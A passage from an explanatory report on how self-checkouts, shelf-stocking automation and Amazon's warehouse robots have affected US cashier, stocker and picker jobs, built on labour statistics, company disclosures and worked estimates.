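| 2022 | 3,296,040 | 1,243,000 |
| 2024 | 3,148,030 | 1,066,000 |
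| 2025 | 3,089,410 | 1,005,000 |

Supermarkets were already installing self-checkouts in the early 2000s, yet the number of cashiers grew by 9 percent between 2000 and 2018. The number fell after the 2008–2009 recession and then recovered. Shop-floor employment as a whole grew more slowly. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Retail Jobs Among the Most Common Occupations* (2020), the combined number of cashiers, retail salespeople and their supervisors rose from 9.6 million in 2010 to 9.8 million in 2018.

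Supermarket jobs recovered after each recession, which Andrews took as a sign that self-checkouts were not cutting labour. The number of cashiers has fallen since 2018 and has not recovered, but only 7 percent of the loss came before the pandemic. Almost half came between May 2019 and May 2020, and 38 percent after May 2022, when shops were open again.

The employer survey probably understates how sharply cashier jobs fell in 2020. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the survey scales its estimates to the average of employment in May and the previous November, so half of the benchmark for May 2020 dates from before the pandemic. The survey shows a 7 percent fall that year, while the number of full-time cashiers in the household survey fell by 22 percent.

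The number of full-time cashiers also fell faster over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, by 28 percent compared with 14 percent for all cashiers. If employers replaced full-time jobs with part-time ones, total hours worked fell by more than the number of cashiers. But the two figures come from surveys that count people differently, so the gap is only a hint that employers cut hours and doesn't show by how much.

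The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that its employer survey is a weak guide to change over time because it pools three years of responses. In 2018 the bureau weighted those responses to represent all employers, but the estimates in *Occupational Employment and Wages — May 2025* (2026) come from a model. Some of the 15 percent fall could come from this change in method, although no published figure shows how much.

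### Which kinds of shop lost cashiers

Self-checkout is common in supermarkets and big general stores but rare at petrol stations, so figures by industry are more informative than the total. The 2019 and 2022 figures below come from the bureau's annual profiles of cashiers. The 2025 figures come mainly from its industry profiles, *General Merchandise Stores*, *Food and Beverage Stores* and *Gasoline Stations*.

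| Industry | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 | Change, 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General merchandise shops | 764,880 | 587,360 | 496,330 | −268,550 (−35%) |
| Food and drink shops | 940,170 | 886,540 | 933,680 | −6,490 (−1%) |
| Petrol stations | 616,320 | 607,580 | 589,470 | −26,850 (−4%) |
| Restaurants | 345,220 | 329,720 | about 340,000 | little change |
| Everything else | 930,040 | 884,840 | about 730,000 | about −200,000 (−22%) |
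| All cashiers | 3,596,630 | 3,296,040 | 3,089,410 | −507,220 (−14%) |

The restaurant figure for 2025 is approximate because it comes from a rounded share and includes bars and caterers. "Everything else" is what remains after subtracting the other rows, and it covers pharmacies, clothing shops, hardware shops and many smaller employers.

General merchandise shops, such as Walmart and Target, account for more than half of the national loss of cashier jobs. Food shops lost almost no cashiers, although self-checkout is at least as common there. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for food shops leave out supercentres and warehouse clubs, so a cashier in the grocery half of a Walmart Supercenter counts under general merchandise. The comparison is therefore largely between supermarket chains and the supercentres and warehouse clubs that compete with them.

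Several things could explain why self-checkout spread in supermarkets without reducing their cashier numbers. Supermarkets may have made most of their cuts before 2019. They may have shortened shifts instead of reducing staff, or given cashiers other duties without changing their job title. Employees who watch the machines also still count as cashiers. Union contracts like the one Andrews described may have slowed the losses at some chains too.

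In general merchandise, by contrast, cashiers fell from 24 percent of the workforce in 2019 to 18 percent in 2022. Total jobs in the industry rose by about 90,000 over the same period, so these retailers were adding other employees while they cut cashiers. Part of the increase may reflect a new industry classification, which groups online sellers with shops that sell the same goods. Online sellers employ few cashiers, so including them could raise total employment but could hardly have reduced the number of cashiers.

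### Sales and working hours

The number of cashiers could have fallen because stores sold less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes yearly changes in hours and output for each industry, and retail output is roughly sales adjusted for price changes. The table compounds the changes from 2022 to 2025, using the bureau's *Retail Trade* for the sector as a whole. The first row compares all US cashiers, about 83 percent of whom work in retail, with retail hours and output.

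| Percentage change, 2022–2025 | Cashiers | Hours of all employees | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole retail sector | −6.3 | −2.2 | +7.2 |
| General merchandise shops | −15.5 | +3.5 | +3.0 |
| Food and drink shops | +5.3 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Petrol stations | −3.0 | +2.0 | −0.6 |

Retailers sold 7 percent more goods with 2 percent fewer hours of work, but sales hardly grew in the shops where most cashiers work. Most of the growth came from other kinds of retailer, many of which sell online and need no cashiers. So even without self-checkout, the number of cashiers would probably not have grown in line with retail sales.

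In general merchandise shops, total hours rose by 3.5 percent while the number of cashiers fell by 15.5 percent. If self-checkout freed hours at the tills, these retailers used at least as many on other work, such as picking items for online orders. Self-checkout would then have displaced cashiers from a task without reducing total work, as in the earlier example of a shop that moves 100 spare cashier hours to stocking. Cashiers who could not or did not want to do the new work may still have lost their jobs.

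### Other reasons for the fall

The Bureau of Labor Statistics names both self-checkout and online sales as reasons why it expects fewer cashiers. Online orders reduce cashier work without any machine at the checkout, because the goods don't go through a shop's tills. The same is true when a shopper pays in an app and collects the groceries from the car park, even though the shop makes the sale and its employees pick the goods.

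Shop closures are a less likely explanation for the losses in general merchandise. The number of these shops rose from 65,790 to 67,001 during 2021, in the middle of the steepest fall in their cashier numbers. But the count does not reflect how many cashiers each shop employs. If a department store with 40 cashiers closes and a discount shop with six opens, the number of shops stays the same and 34 cashier jobs disappear.

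Combined roles, which can turn cashiers into stockers on paper, may matter more. Suppose a store gives ten cashiers and ten stockers the same job, "store associate", and all 20 spend two-fifths of their time at the tills. If the employer reports them all as stockers, the statistics lose ten cashiers, although the store still uses the equivalent of eight full-time people at its tills. Such a change would produce the rising hours and falling cashier numbers seen in general merchandise. So would self-checkout if stores moved cashiers to other work, and the published figures can't separate the two.

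A change in the official occupation codes is a smaller problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics switched to a new version of the codes between its May 2019 and May 2021 estimates, but the code and definition for cashiers barely changed. Confusion is most likely in restaurants, where an employee who takes payment at a burger counter could be counted under cashiers or under "fast food and counter workers". The second category has 3.9 million jobs, according to the bureau's *Employment for the largest occupations, May 2025*. If employers moved only 2 percent of that number from one category to the other, the cashier count would change by about 77,000. However, the number of restaurant cashiers has stayed fairly steady, so there is little sign of a large shift.

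Labour shortages could also have reduced cashier numbers, and wages offer some evidence that they did. The median cashier earned $10.78 an hour in 2018 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational Employment and Wages — May 2018*, 2019) and $15.81 in 2025, an increase of 47 percent, while the average wage across all occupations rose by 34 percent. If falling demand for cashiers had been the only influence, their pay should have risen more slowly than other workers' pay. The faster rise suggests that fewer people were willing to do the job at the old wage, that minimum-wage laws pushed pay up, or both.

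Retailers can cut cashier jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled because so many workers leave. About 636,000 people, or 4 percent of the retail workforce, left their jobs in September 2026. If cashiers leave at the same rate, about 1.5 million do so each year. The number of cashiers fell by about 69,000 a year between 2022 and 2025, which employers could have achieved by leaving one vacancy in 22 unfilled. The statistics don't show whether they did so because a machine had made the job unnecessary or because nobody suitable applied.

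### What share could be due to the machines?

The loss can't be divided neatly among these causes, even in principle, because some of them work together. For example, a shop that can't fill two cashier jobs might buy self-checkouts instead and stop advertising the jobs. It would not have bought the machines without the shortage, and it would still be trying to hire if it had not bought them. Each cause therefore accounts for both lost jobs, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

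The table shows how much of the fall of 507,220 cashier jobs between 2019 and 2025 would be due to self-checkout under four different assumptions.

| Assumption | Cashier jobs lost to self-checkout | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Every food and general merchandise shop lost 4 to 6 percent of its cashiers, as the Korean office-supplies shops did | 70,000–102,000 | 14–20% |
| Without self-checkout, cashier numbers in these shops would have followed those at petrol stations | 201,000 | 40% |
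| Self-checkout caused the whole fall in food and general merchandise shops, and none elsewhere | 275,000 | 54% |
| Without self-checkout, cashiers would have kept their 2019 share of all US jobs | 720,000 | 142% |

The Korean estimate comes from three small shops. Many American stores already had self-checkouts in 2019, so part of their adjustment came earlier. But a big store with 15 tills can cut staff more easily than a shop with two or three cashiers, so the Korean estimate could understate the effect at Walmart.

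The comparison with petrol stations is a crude difference-in-differences that compares industries instead of shops. Cashier numbers at petrol stations fell by 4 percent. If food and general merchandise shops would have lost the same share without self-checkout, the remaining 201,000 job losses are its estimated effect. But general merchandise shops did 31 percentage points worse than petrol stations, while food shops did 4 points better. Self-checkout can hardly have destroyed a third of the cashier jobs in one industry and created jobs in the other, so something else must differ between them.

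The 54 percent figure attributes the whole fall in food and general merchandise shops to self-checkout, ignoring online orders and combined roles. It is still not a strict upper limit, because pharmacies and hardware shops also have self-checkouts, and because cashier numbers might have risen without them. The last row shows an extreme case, in which cashiers keep their 2019 share of US jobs. They held about 24.5 of every 1,000 jobs in 2019 and 19.9 in 2025, and at the earlier share there would have been 3.8 million cashiers in 2025. Sales in the shops that employ them grew far too slowly to make that likely, but the calculation shows that self-checkout could have displaced more work than the fall in jobs accounts for.

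The evidence best fits the lower half of the range, at least for headcounts. Food shops, where customers have used self-checkouts for two decades, employ nearly as many cashiers as in 2019. General merchandise shops changed so much else that self-checkout can't explain all their cashier losses. Cashiers' hours could have fallen more than headcounts, as the fall in full-time cashiers suggests, but no official series measures those hours by industry.

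### Do higher wages speed up the replacement?

Economists have looked to minimum-wage increases for a clearer test. When a state raises its minimum wage, cashiers' work becomes more expensive there on a known date, while the price of a machine stays the same. If employers can replace cashiers with machines, they should do so faster in that state than elsewhere.

The hypothetical supermarket from earlier shows how strong the incentive can be. If self-checkout saves it 250 hours a week, the shop gains about $2,130 a week at the 2025 median wage, after the extra shrink but before paying for the machines. At the 2019 median wage of $11.37 an hour, the gain would have been only $1,020. A 39 percent rise in wages doubles the gain because the cost of the extra shrink stays the same.

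Aaronson and Phelan (2019), in *Wage Shocks and the Technological Substitution of Low‐wage Jobs*, tested the idea across low-wage work, grouping occupations by their tasks. Cognitively routine jobs involve handling information by fixed rules, as a cashier does when ringing up a sale. Manually routine jobs involve repeated physical movements. Other low-wage jobs, including many that consist of dealing with people, follow no fixed routine.

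Aaronson and Phelan used changes in US minimum-wage laws between 1999 and 2009 to study low-wage employment. After minimum-wage increases, employment in cognitively routine occupations fell relative to other low-wage occupations, but they found no such decline in manually routine or non-routine jobs. Their summary for LSE names cashiers and clerks as examples of the jobs at risk. The difference between occupations is what one would expect if employers were buying machines that process transactions, because a general fall in hiring would have affected the other low-wage jobs as well.

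Growth in other low-wage employment offset most of the lost jobs, so the short-run effect on individual workers' chances of having a job was small. However, Aaronson and Phelan found that the wages of people who had worked in cognitively routine jobs fell relative to those of other workers. A cashier could therefore find another job and still be worse off, which counts of cashiers or of total employment would not show.

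Aaronson and Phelan (2024) found in their follow-up, *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets*, that automation had accelerated since the 2008–2009 financial crisis and was replacing a wider range of routine low-wage jobs. Jobs that involve dealing with people were still growing but, unlike before the crisis, not by enough to make up for the losses.

An acceleration after 2009 is compatible with the national series, in which the number of cashiers grew by almost 10 percent between 2011 and 2018, because Aaronson and Phelan measured relative changes. If the number of cashiers grows by 2 percent in a state that raises its minimum wage and by 5 percent in one that does not, the higher wage has reduced cashier employment below what it would have been, even though the number rose in both states. Job growth in a recovering economy can hide a good deal of automation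 in the same way.

These studies also have limits as evidence about self-checkout. Aaronson and Phelan inferred the use of technology from which occupations shrank, so a fall in cashier jobs could have other explanations. A shop that pays higher wages might raise its prices and lose customers to online sellers, or it might merge its cashier and stocking jobs. Either would reduce the number of cashiers even if the shop installed no new machines.

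Comparing occupations can also exaggerate the loss of cashier jobs. Suppose a minimum-wage rise cuts cashier jobs from 100 to 97, and two of the three people affected move into non-routine jobs, which grow from 100 to 102. The gap between the two groups widens by five jobs, although only three cashier jobs were lost. The error is larger when displaced workers can more easily find other low-wage work.

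The results also don't show how long the effect lasts. A chain that planned to install self-checkouts in 2027 might do so in 2025 because a higher minimum wage raised its wage bill. A researcher comparing states in 2026 would attribute the lost cashier jobs to the minimum wage, but by 2028 the states would look the same, because the higher wage would have sped up the job losses without adding to the eventual total.

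Aaronson and Phelan's evidence also predates most of the fall in cashier numbers. Their follow-up working paper, *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets* (July 2020), covers the decade after the financial crisis. Cashiers' pay has since risen much faster than average, partly because of new laws and partly because of a labour shortage. If employers respond to a shortage as they do to a minimum-wage rise, Aaronson and Phelan's results imply that machines replaced cashiers faster after 2020. But a minimum-wage rise reduces the number of cashiers employers want. In a shortage, employers can't hire as many as they want, so some of the machines they buy will do work that no one was available to do.

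## Has automation reduced the number of shelf stockers?

Machines have so far taken over fewer tasks from shelf stockers than from cashiers. The official count of stockers grew by about a third between 2019 and 2025, while the number of cashiers fell. But the stocker count also includes people who pick orders, so the number who mainly fill shelves could have risen or fallen. The machines retailers have bought mostly handle work done before and after goods go on the shelf.

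### The steps in stocking a shelf

The table splits the job into seven steps. The hours are invented and describe a shop that spends 100 hours on stocking. The last column assumes that the shop buys every type of machine now in use and that each one works about as well as retailers claim.

| Step | What machines do today | Hours by hand | Hours with machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unload the trailer | Warehouse robots stack the boxes on pallets, so employees wheel off pallets instead of lifting out boxes | 8 | 1 |
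| Sort the boxes by aisle | The same robots sort them before the trailer leaves | 8 | 1 |
| Carry them to the aisle | Little: employees pull the pallets | 9 | 9 |
| Place the goods on the shelf | Almost nothing | 50 | 50 |
| Rotate stock, so the oldest sells first | Almost nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Check for gaps | Robots and cameras, in some chains | 7 | 2 |
| Change prices | Electronic labels | 8 | 1 |
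| Total | | 100 | 74 |

Even if the shop used every machine, it would save only about a quarter of its stocking hours, because no machine does the largest step, placing the goods. If that step took 65 of the 100 hours and the other steps took proportionally less time, the shop would save 18 hours.

### Deliveries sorted by aisle

Warehouse employees used to pack each of Walmart's 53-foot trailers by hand, fitting boxes in wherever there was space, according to Walmart's *Chain Reaction* (2021). Shop employees then unloaded the boxes by hand and took them where they needed to go. Walmart has been replacing this process with a system from the robotics company Symbotic, in which mobile robots store the boxes and other robots stack them on pallets made up for a particular shop and aisle. It first planned to install the system in 25 of its 42 regional distribution centres, and in May 2022 extended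 the plan to all 42. In its automated grocery warehouses, Walmart builds pallets by department, with fragile goods such as eggs near the top (Walmart, 2024).

With the system, employees no longer pack the trailer by hand at the warehouse or sort its contents in the shop's back room. *Walmart's AI Warehouses Slash Time for Store Workers to Unload Trucks* (2026) reports that David Guggina, who runs Walmart's US business, told an investor conference in June 2026 that the pallets let a shop unload a trailer "in minutes". The same work used to take hours.

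That is an executive's description, not a measurement of paid hours, and it covers only the unloading. Someone still has to pull each pallet to its aisle, open the boxes and fill the shelf, and an employee who finishes unloading sooner can start on that work sooner.

The table compares what Walmart (2023) told investors to expect by the end of January 2026 with the results it later reported (Walmart, 2025, 2026).

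| | Expected in April 2023 | Reported since |
|---|---|---|
| US shops served by automation | About 65 percent | Over 60 percent received "some freight" from automated centres (November 2025) |
| Online fulfilment volume going through automated sites | About 55 percent | Over 50 percent (November 2025), about 50 percent (May 2026) |
| Average cost per unit | Could improve by about 20 percent | "Better unit productivity", with no figure |

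Walmart has installed the machines roughly on schedule but hasn't said how much they save. "Some freight" is also a loose measure, since a shop counts even if most of its trailers still arrive packed by hand.

### Robots that check the shelves

Walmart began testing shelf-scanning robots in more than 50 US shops in 2017, according to Fortune's *Walmart Is Putting Shelf-Scanning Robots in Over 50 U.S. Stores* (2017). The robots, built by Bossa Nova Robotics, drove along the aisles and used cameras to look for empty spaces and wrong prices. Fortune (2018) reported that Walmart wanted to know whether they could do this more cheaply than employees, and that Target and Lowe's were running similar tests.

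By 2020 Walmart had shelf-scanning robots in about 500 shops and planned to expand to 1,000, according to Retail Dive. It ended the contract in November 2020. *Walmart Unplugs Its Fleet of Shelf-Scanning Robots* (Das, 2020) summarises the reasons reported in the Wall Street Journal. Walmart had found simpler methods that worked as well, and John Furner, then head of its US business, worried about how customers would react to the robots. Online orders had also put more employees in the aisles, and they noticed gaps on the shelves as they collected goods.

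The last reason is mainly about cost. An employee who is already walking the aisle to fill an order can report an empty space at almost no extra cost, so a robot that does the same job saves hardly any wages. The Robot Report, a trade publication, objected that this might hold only during the pandemic, when online orders spiked. But Walmart's orders kept growing, and deliveries from its shops more than doubled in the two years to spring 2026, so the order pickers are still in the aisles.

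Other chains reached a different conclusion. Schnuck Markets, a grocer based in St. Louis, later put shelf-scanning robots in shops across its chain and reported fewer empty spaces on its shelves. Fuller shelves help sales, which can justify a robot even if it saves no labour.

A robot that finds more gaps also makes more work for stockers. In the invented shop, the robot cuts checking from seven hours to two. If it also finds 60 gaps that employees would have missed, and each takes three minutes to fill, stockers have three more hours of work. The net saving is then two hours instead of five.

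Walmart (2025) describes a shop where radio tags also help employees find a product on the sales floor or in the back room. The tags shorten the search, but an employee still fetches the item.

### Electronic shelf labels

Changing prices is the most fully automated part of shelf stocking. With electronic labels, an employee approves the changes on a computer, and nobody has to walk the aisles swapping paper tags.

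In June 2024 Walmart (2024) announced that it would expand digital shelf labels from a test shop in Texas to 2,300 shops by 2026. It said that each shop stocked more than 120,000 products and made thousands of price changes a week. Walmart's *How the Shelf Got Smarter and Our Jobs Got Easier* (2026) reported that about 2,300 shops had the labels in March 2026, which met the target, and that Walmart expected them in every US shop within a year. According to Walmart, price changes that took several employees days now take minutes. Employees can also make a label light up to show where stock belongs or where to find an item for an online order, so the labels save some time on placing and picking too.

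Walmart gives no figure for the hours saved. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a grocery shop owner who saved up to 50 labour hours a week and expected to recover the cost in less than two years. One owner's best week is weak evidence, but the figure is plausible, since a shop that changes 5,000 paper tags a week at half a minute each spends about 42 hours on it.

The median US stocker earns about $17.95 an hour, so 50 hours of work a week cost roughly $900, or $47,000 a year. The owner's labels would then have cost less than about $93,000.

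If Walmart's 4,611 US shops each saved 50 hours a week, they would save about 230,000 hours in total, equivalent to 5,800 full-time jobs or less than 0.4 percent of its US workforce. Walmart's shops are bigger than most grocers', so the real saving may be larger, but even 200 hours a week per shop would equal only 1.4 percent of the workforce. Walmart says that employees use the time to serve customers and keep shelves in order. If so, the labels have removed a task without reducing total hours.

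### The official count

The table gives rounded figures, in millions, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' counts of jobs.

| Year | Stockers and order fillers | Cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 2020 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 2023 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 2025 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

Nearly all the growth in stockers and order fillers came between 2020 and 2023. Their number has since fallen by about 2 percent, a change too small to mean much in a survey that pools three years of responses. Over the whole period, the number of stockers and order fillers rose by about 700,000, while the number of cashiers fell by about 500,000.

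The main reason is probably online shopping, because a pickup order skips the till but an employee still has to collect the goods. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects demand for stockers and order fillers to keep growing for this reason, and doesn't mention any growth in shelf filling. Combined cashier and stocking roles may also have moved people from one category to the other.

The official totals don't show whether the number of people who mainly fill shelves rose or fell, because they also include people who mainly pick orders. For example, if 500,000 of the 2.1 million workers in 2019 mainly picked orders, 1.6 million mainly filled shelves. By 2025, that number would have fallen to 1.5 million if 1.3 million of the 2.8 million workers mainly picked orders, but risen to 2 million if only 800,000 did.

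Goods have to go on a shelf before a shop can sell them, including most of those that its employees pick for online orders. Output hardly changed in general merchandise and food shops between 2022 and 2025, so the amount of stocking to do was probably about the same. Faster unloading and fewer paper tags may have slightly reduced the hours it took. Earlier growth in stocking jobs is harder to judge, because shops also hired heavily in the pandemic to keep shelves full.

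### What Walmart has said about its workforce

Walmart is the best company to watch because it has automated its deliveries and price labels on a large scale and has publicly predicted its total staff. At its 2023 investor meeting, it expected to keep the same number of employees or even increase it as new roles appeared. Furner told investors there that the company would have less manual labour and, over time, "the same or more associates" in a larger business, according to the transcript of Walmart's *2023 Investment Community Meeting* (2023).

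By September 2025 Walmart no longer predicted growth in its headcount, and planned to hold it at around 2.1 million worldwide for three years while the mix of jobs changed (Fortune, 2025). Furner, who became chief executive in early 2026, expected "roughly the same number of people" in two, three and five years (Fortune, 2026). In June 2026 Walmart was still telling its staff that AI would improve their jobs, not take them (Burleigh, 2026, *Walmart has a message for its 2.1 million workers*).

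So far the headcount has stayed close to these predictions. The table's first row comes from Robotics 24/7's *Symbotic and Walmart Expand Partnership to Implement Automation*, the second from Walmart's 2023 announcement and the third from Walmart's *Annual Report 2026* (2026). Walmart's financial year ends in January.

| Financial year | Revenue | Employees worldwide | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
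| 2021 | $559 billion | 2.2 million | $254,000 |
| 2023 | $611 billion | 2.1 million | $291,000 |
| 2026 | $713 billion | 2.1 million | $340,000 |

Walmart's revenue per employee rose by about a third in five years, but inflation explains much of that. Income from advertising and from other sellers on Walmart's website also grew, and those businesses need few extra staff. The fall from 2.2 to 2.1 million employees isn't clear evidence of automation either, because Walmart operated in 24 countries at the time of the first figure and 19 at the time of the last. Walmart also rounds to the nearest 100,000, so a loss or gain of tens of thousands of jobs might not show in these figures.

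A stable headcount can still mean fewer jobs than there would otherwise have been. In 2023 Walmart set a target of about 4 percent sales growth a year. If sales grow at that rate for three years and staff numbers don't change, sales per employee rise 12.5 percent. To keep sales per employee constant, Walmart would have to hire about 260,000 more people, or closer to 130,000 if half the growth comes from higher prices.

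Automation could account for only part of that gap, and the total doesn't show which jobs would be involved. Walmart has about 1.6 million employees in the United States. Its annual report gives the shares who are hourly (92 percent) and full-time (68 percent), but not how many stock shelves. According to Fortune, the company tracks which types of job are growing and shrinking. If those records separate shelf filling from order picking, they could show whether automation has reduced the number of stockers at Walmart, which the national statistics can't show for the whole country.

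## Which steps of warehouse picking can robots do, and what is left for people?

Warehouse robots do far more of the carrying than the grasping. The clearest evidence comes from Amazon, which uses more robots than almost any other company and whose engineers have published test results. In October 2026 it had more than a million robots, but only several thousand were arms that can pick up a product or parcel, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), which draws on an Ars Technica interview with Amazon's robotics head, Scott Dresser. Most of the others move shelves, carts or parcels.

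The table follows an item through an Amazon fulfilment centre. Stowing means putting goods into storage.

| Step | What machines do | Use in 2026 | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving | Conveyors carry goods to the stowing stations | Common | Check goods for damage |
| Stowing | Vulcan arms push items into shelves | A few sites | Nearly all stowing |
| Storage | Drive units move whole shelves | Standard at robotic sites | Clear fallen goods, repair robots |
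| Picking | Drive units bring shelves to the picker; Vulcan arms take out some items | Drive units standard at robotic sites, arms at a few | Nearly all grasping |
| Packing | Machines box and label many standard products | Some sites | Pack the rest |
| Sorting | Robin and Cardinal arms lift parcels onto small robots or into carts | Robin in dozens of warehouses by 2024 | Clear faults, deal with bad labels |
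| Loading | Proteus robots take carts to the dock | Some sites | Load the trucks |

Amazon says robots play a role in completing 75 percent of its orders. The technology publication BTW Media points out that an order counts even if a robot only brought the shelf and a person picked, checked and packed the goods, so the figure is not the share of the work that robots do.

### Bringing the shelf to the worker

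In a warehouse without robots, pickers walk the aisles with a cart and look for each item. In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, which made a goods-to-person system. In this system, low, flat robots called drive units slide under a free-standing set of shelves, called a pod, lift it and carry it to a station at the edge of the storage area. The worker there finds the item, scans it and puts it in a container. The robot then takes the pod away and another robot brings the next one.

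Drive units navigate by reading markers on the floor, and central software assigns their trips. Amazon keeps people off most of this floor, so the robots work in a much more predictable place than a shop aisle. One current model, Hercules, lifts about 567 kilograms and is 20 centimetres high.

Amazon spreads copies of the same product across many pods, more or less at random, so that two stations are less likely to need the same pod at once. Software then chooses which copy a worker should pick, a problem Amazon's researchers describe in *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers* (2023). A good choice saves trips, because a pod that holds three items customers have ordered can supply all three in one journey.

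The highest compartments of a pod are about 2.4 metres up, so workers need a ladder to reach them. Sequoia, a newer system that Amazon first installed in Houston in 2023, brings workers containers instead of shelves and holds them at a height between the worker's thighs and chest. After the worker takes out the ordered items, a robotic arm called Sparrow combines the leftover stock so that full containers go back to storage.

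Other retailers use mobile robots that carry containers while people collect the goods from fixed shelves. *CARVS* (2026) describes such a warehouse, in which people pick and pack because grippers can't yet handle every product reliably. Many warehouses have neither kind of robot. Kowalski (2025), in *Unfulfilled*, studied an American online retailer that used robots in about a third of its roughly 25 fulfilment centres, conveyors in another third and hand-pulled carts in the rest.

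### How much faster is picking without the walk?

A picker's speed depends on the seconds spent on each item:

Items per hour = 3,600 ÷ (walking + handling + waiting)

Handling includes finding, grasping and scanning the item. As an invented example, suppose a picker with a cart spends 18 seconds walking and 18 seconds handling for each item, which makes 100 items an hour. Removing the walk would double the rate to 200 if the next pod were always in place. But *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes robotic stowing stations where a change of pod takes about 6 seconds. If it takes as long at a picking station and the worker takes two items from each pod, the wait adds 3 seconds an item and the rate falls to about 171.

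In the table, the share of time a picker with a cart spends walking varies, while the starting rate stays at 100 items an hour.

| Share of time spent walking | Items per hour with no waiting | Items per hour with 3 seconds' wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 143 | 128 |
| 50 percent | 200 | 171 |
| 60 percent | 250 | 207 |
| 70 percent | 333 | 261 |

Workers at Amazon's robotic sites have reported online that managers in some cases expect two to three times the usual picking rate, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*. Assuming a 3-second wait, walking would have taken up 58 percent of a picker's time if the rate doubled, and 75 percent if it tripled. The real shares could be lower, because pickers may also be handling each item faster.

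At 171 items an hour, orders that used to take 100 picker hours take about 58, so the machine displaces a lot of labour without ever touching the product. Grasping also becomes a much bigger part of the job, since a picker who used to spend half of each hour handling goods now spends about six-sevenths of it doing so.

### Why grasping is harder than carrying

A drive unit always lifts the same kind of pod, but an arm that picks products has to handle more than a million different items in a single warehouse, according to Hudson and colleagues, and new ones keep arriving. Many are soft, shiny or fragile. Amazon's pods make picking harder, because each compartment is about a foot square, can hold up to ten items and has elastic bands across the front to stop goods falling out.

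Aaron Parness, a director of applied science at Amazon Robotics, holds a weekly meeting where his team watches videos of its robots failing. Church describes one robot that squeezed yoghurt pouches too hard and another that picked one shampoo bottle and brought down ten more (*No Guarantee Jobs Will Remain In Amazon's Robot Rollout*). The team that won Amazon's 2016 picking contest estimated that its robot handled about 100 items an hour, compared with 400 for a person (*Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016*, 2016).

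Parcels are easier for robots to pick than loose items, because a soft toy or a cable is already packed in a labelled box or bag. Amazon's Robin arm uses suction to lift one parcel at a time from a pile. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023), by Amazon researchers, describes software that learned from past picks to predict which grasp would work. In a comparison with about 1.16 million picks for each method, the software succeeded 93.7 percent of the time, against 92.3 percent for the best fixed rule, which meant almost a fifth fewer failures.

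The manager of Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, told Business Insider that a Robin arm can do the sorting work of two to seven people (reported in Stenlund 2026, *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv*). That range is too wide to give a reliable estimate of hours saved, and it doesn't count the people who clear faults.

### How far have the arms come?

Vulcan is Amazon's main attempt to automate work inside the pods. Earlier arms relied on cameras and suction, while Vulcan also measures force, so it can push goods aside without crushing them. Amazon has built separate versions for stowing and picking.

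#### Stowing

The stowing robot holds an item between two paddles fitted with small conveyor belts. A second machine pulls the elastic bands open, a thin metal plank pushes the stored goods together, and the belts feed the new item into the gap. Hudson and colleagues analysed 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse and found that the robot stowed the item correctly in 85.9 percent. In another 9.3 percent it failed but kept hold of the item, so it could try again. The remaining 4.8 percent were defects, mostly goods that fell on the floor.

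In March 2025 the robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor stowed 243. But one person can feed three robots, and so put away 672 items an hour. The system's designers want it to handle 80 percent of items. At that share, stowing 1,000 items would take about 2 hours of human work, compared with 4.1 hours if people stowed them all by hand. People would spend 1.2 of those 2 hours feeding 800 items to the robots and 0.8 hours stowing the other 200.

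That estimate is optimistic. At the measured rates, each robot drops about ten items an hour, which somebody has to pick up. The calculation also leaves out technicians, and the goods left for people are probably slower to pick.

Amazon could also give the robots only the top rows, so workers would not need a stepladder. Hudson and colleagues estimate that people would then stow the remaining goods 4.5 percent faster. If the top rows took a fifth of all items, total stowing time would fall by about 16 percent instead of by half. This is closer to how Amazon was using Vulcan in November 2025, when the robot handled the top and bottom shelves at only a couple of sites, according to Fortune (2025). By March 2026 a large robotic stowing system was also running at a warehouse in Garner, North Carolina, according to QOSHE's *What will the robot jobs apocalypse look like?* (2026).

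#### Picking

The picking version has to find a particular item in a crowded compartment and pull it out with a suction tool. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes the system, which Amazon tried in one warehouse from October 2024 to March 2025. BTW Media gives the results for the last three months, when software screened requests for suitability and sent the robot 6,561 of them.

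| Stage | Number | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the robot | 6,561 | 100 percent |
| Attempts to pull out the item | 5,157 | 78.6 percent |
| Successful picks | 4,690 | 71.5 percent |

The robot succeeded in 90.9 percent of its attempts but completed only 71.5 percent of its requests. For most of the requests it did not complete, the software found no safe way to reach the item, for example because other goods were in front of it. A drive unit then had to take the pod to a person, and the extra journey can add to congestion on the floor.

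Vulcan can handle about 75 percent of the million kinds of item at Amazon's warehouse in Spokane, Washington, according to Barchart. This is a share of products, and customers may order the items the robot can't handle more or less often than the rest. If 75 percent of requests were for items it can handle and it completed 71.5 percent of those, it would fill about 54 percent of requests and people would fill the other 46 percent.

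These results come from early 2025, and the arms have probably improved since. Amazon expected to more than double its number of arms in 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027, according to Huxiu.

#### Blue Jay

Amazon's announcement of its Blue Jay robot revealed little about how it would later be used. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), published on Amazon's website in October 2025, described Blue Jay as a set of coordinated arms that combined three robotic stations into one. It could pick, stow and consolidate about 75 percent of the item types Amazon stores. Amazon was already testing it at a site in South Carolina and planned to make it a core technology for same-day delivery sites.

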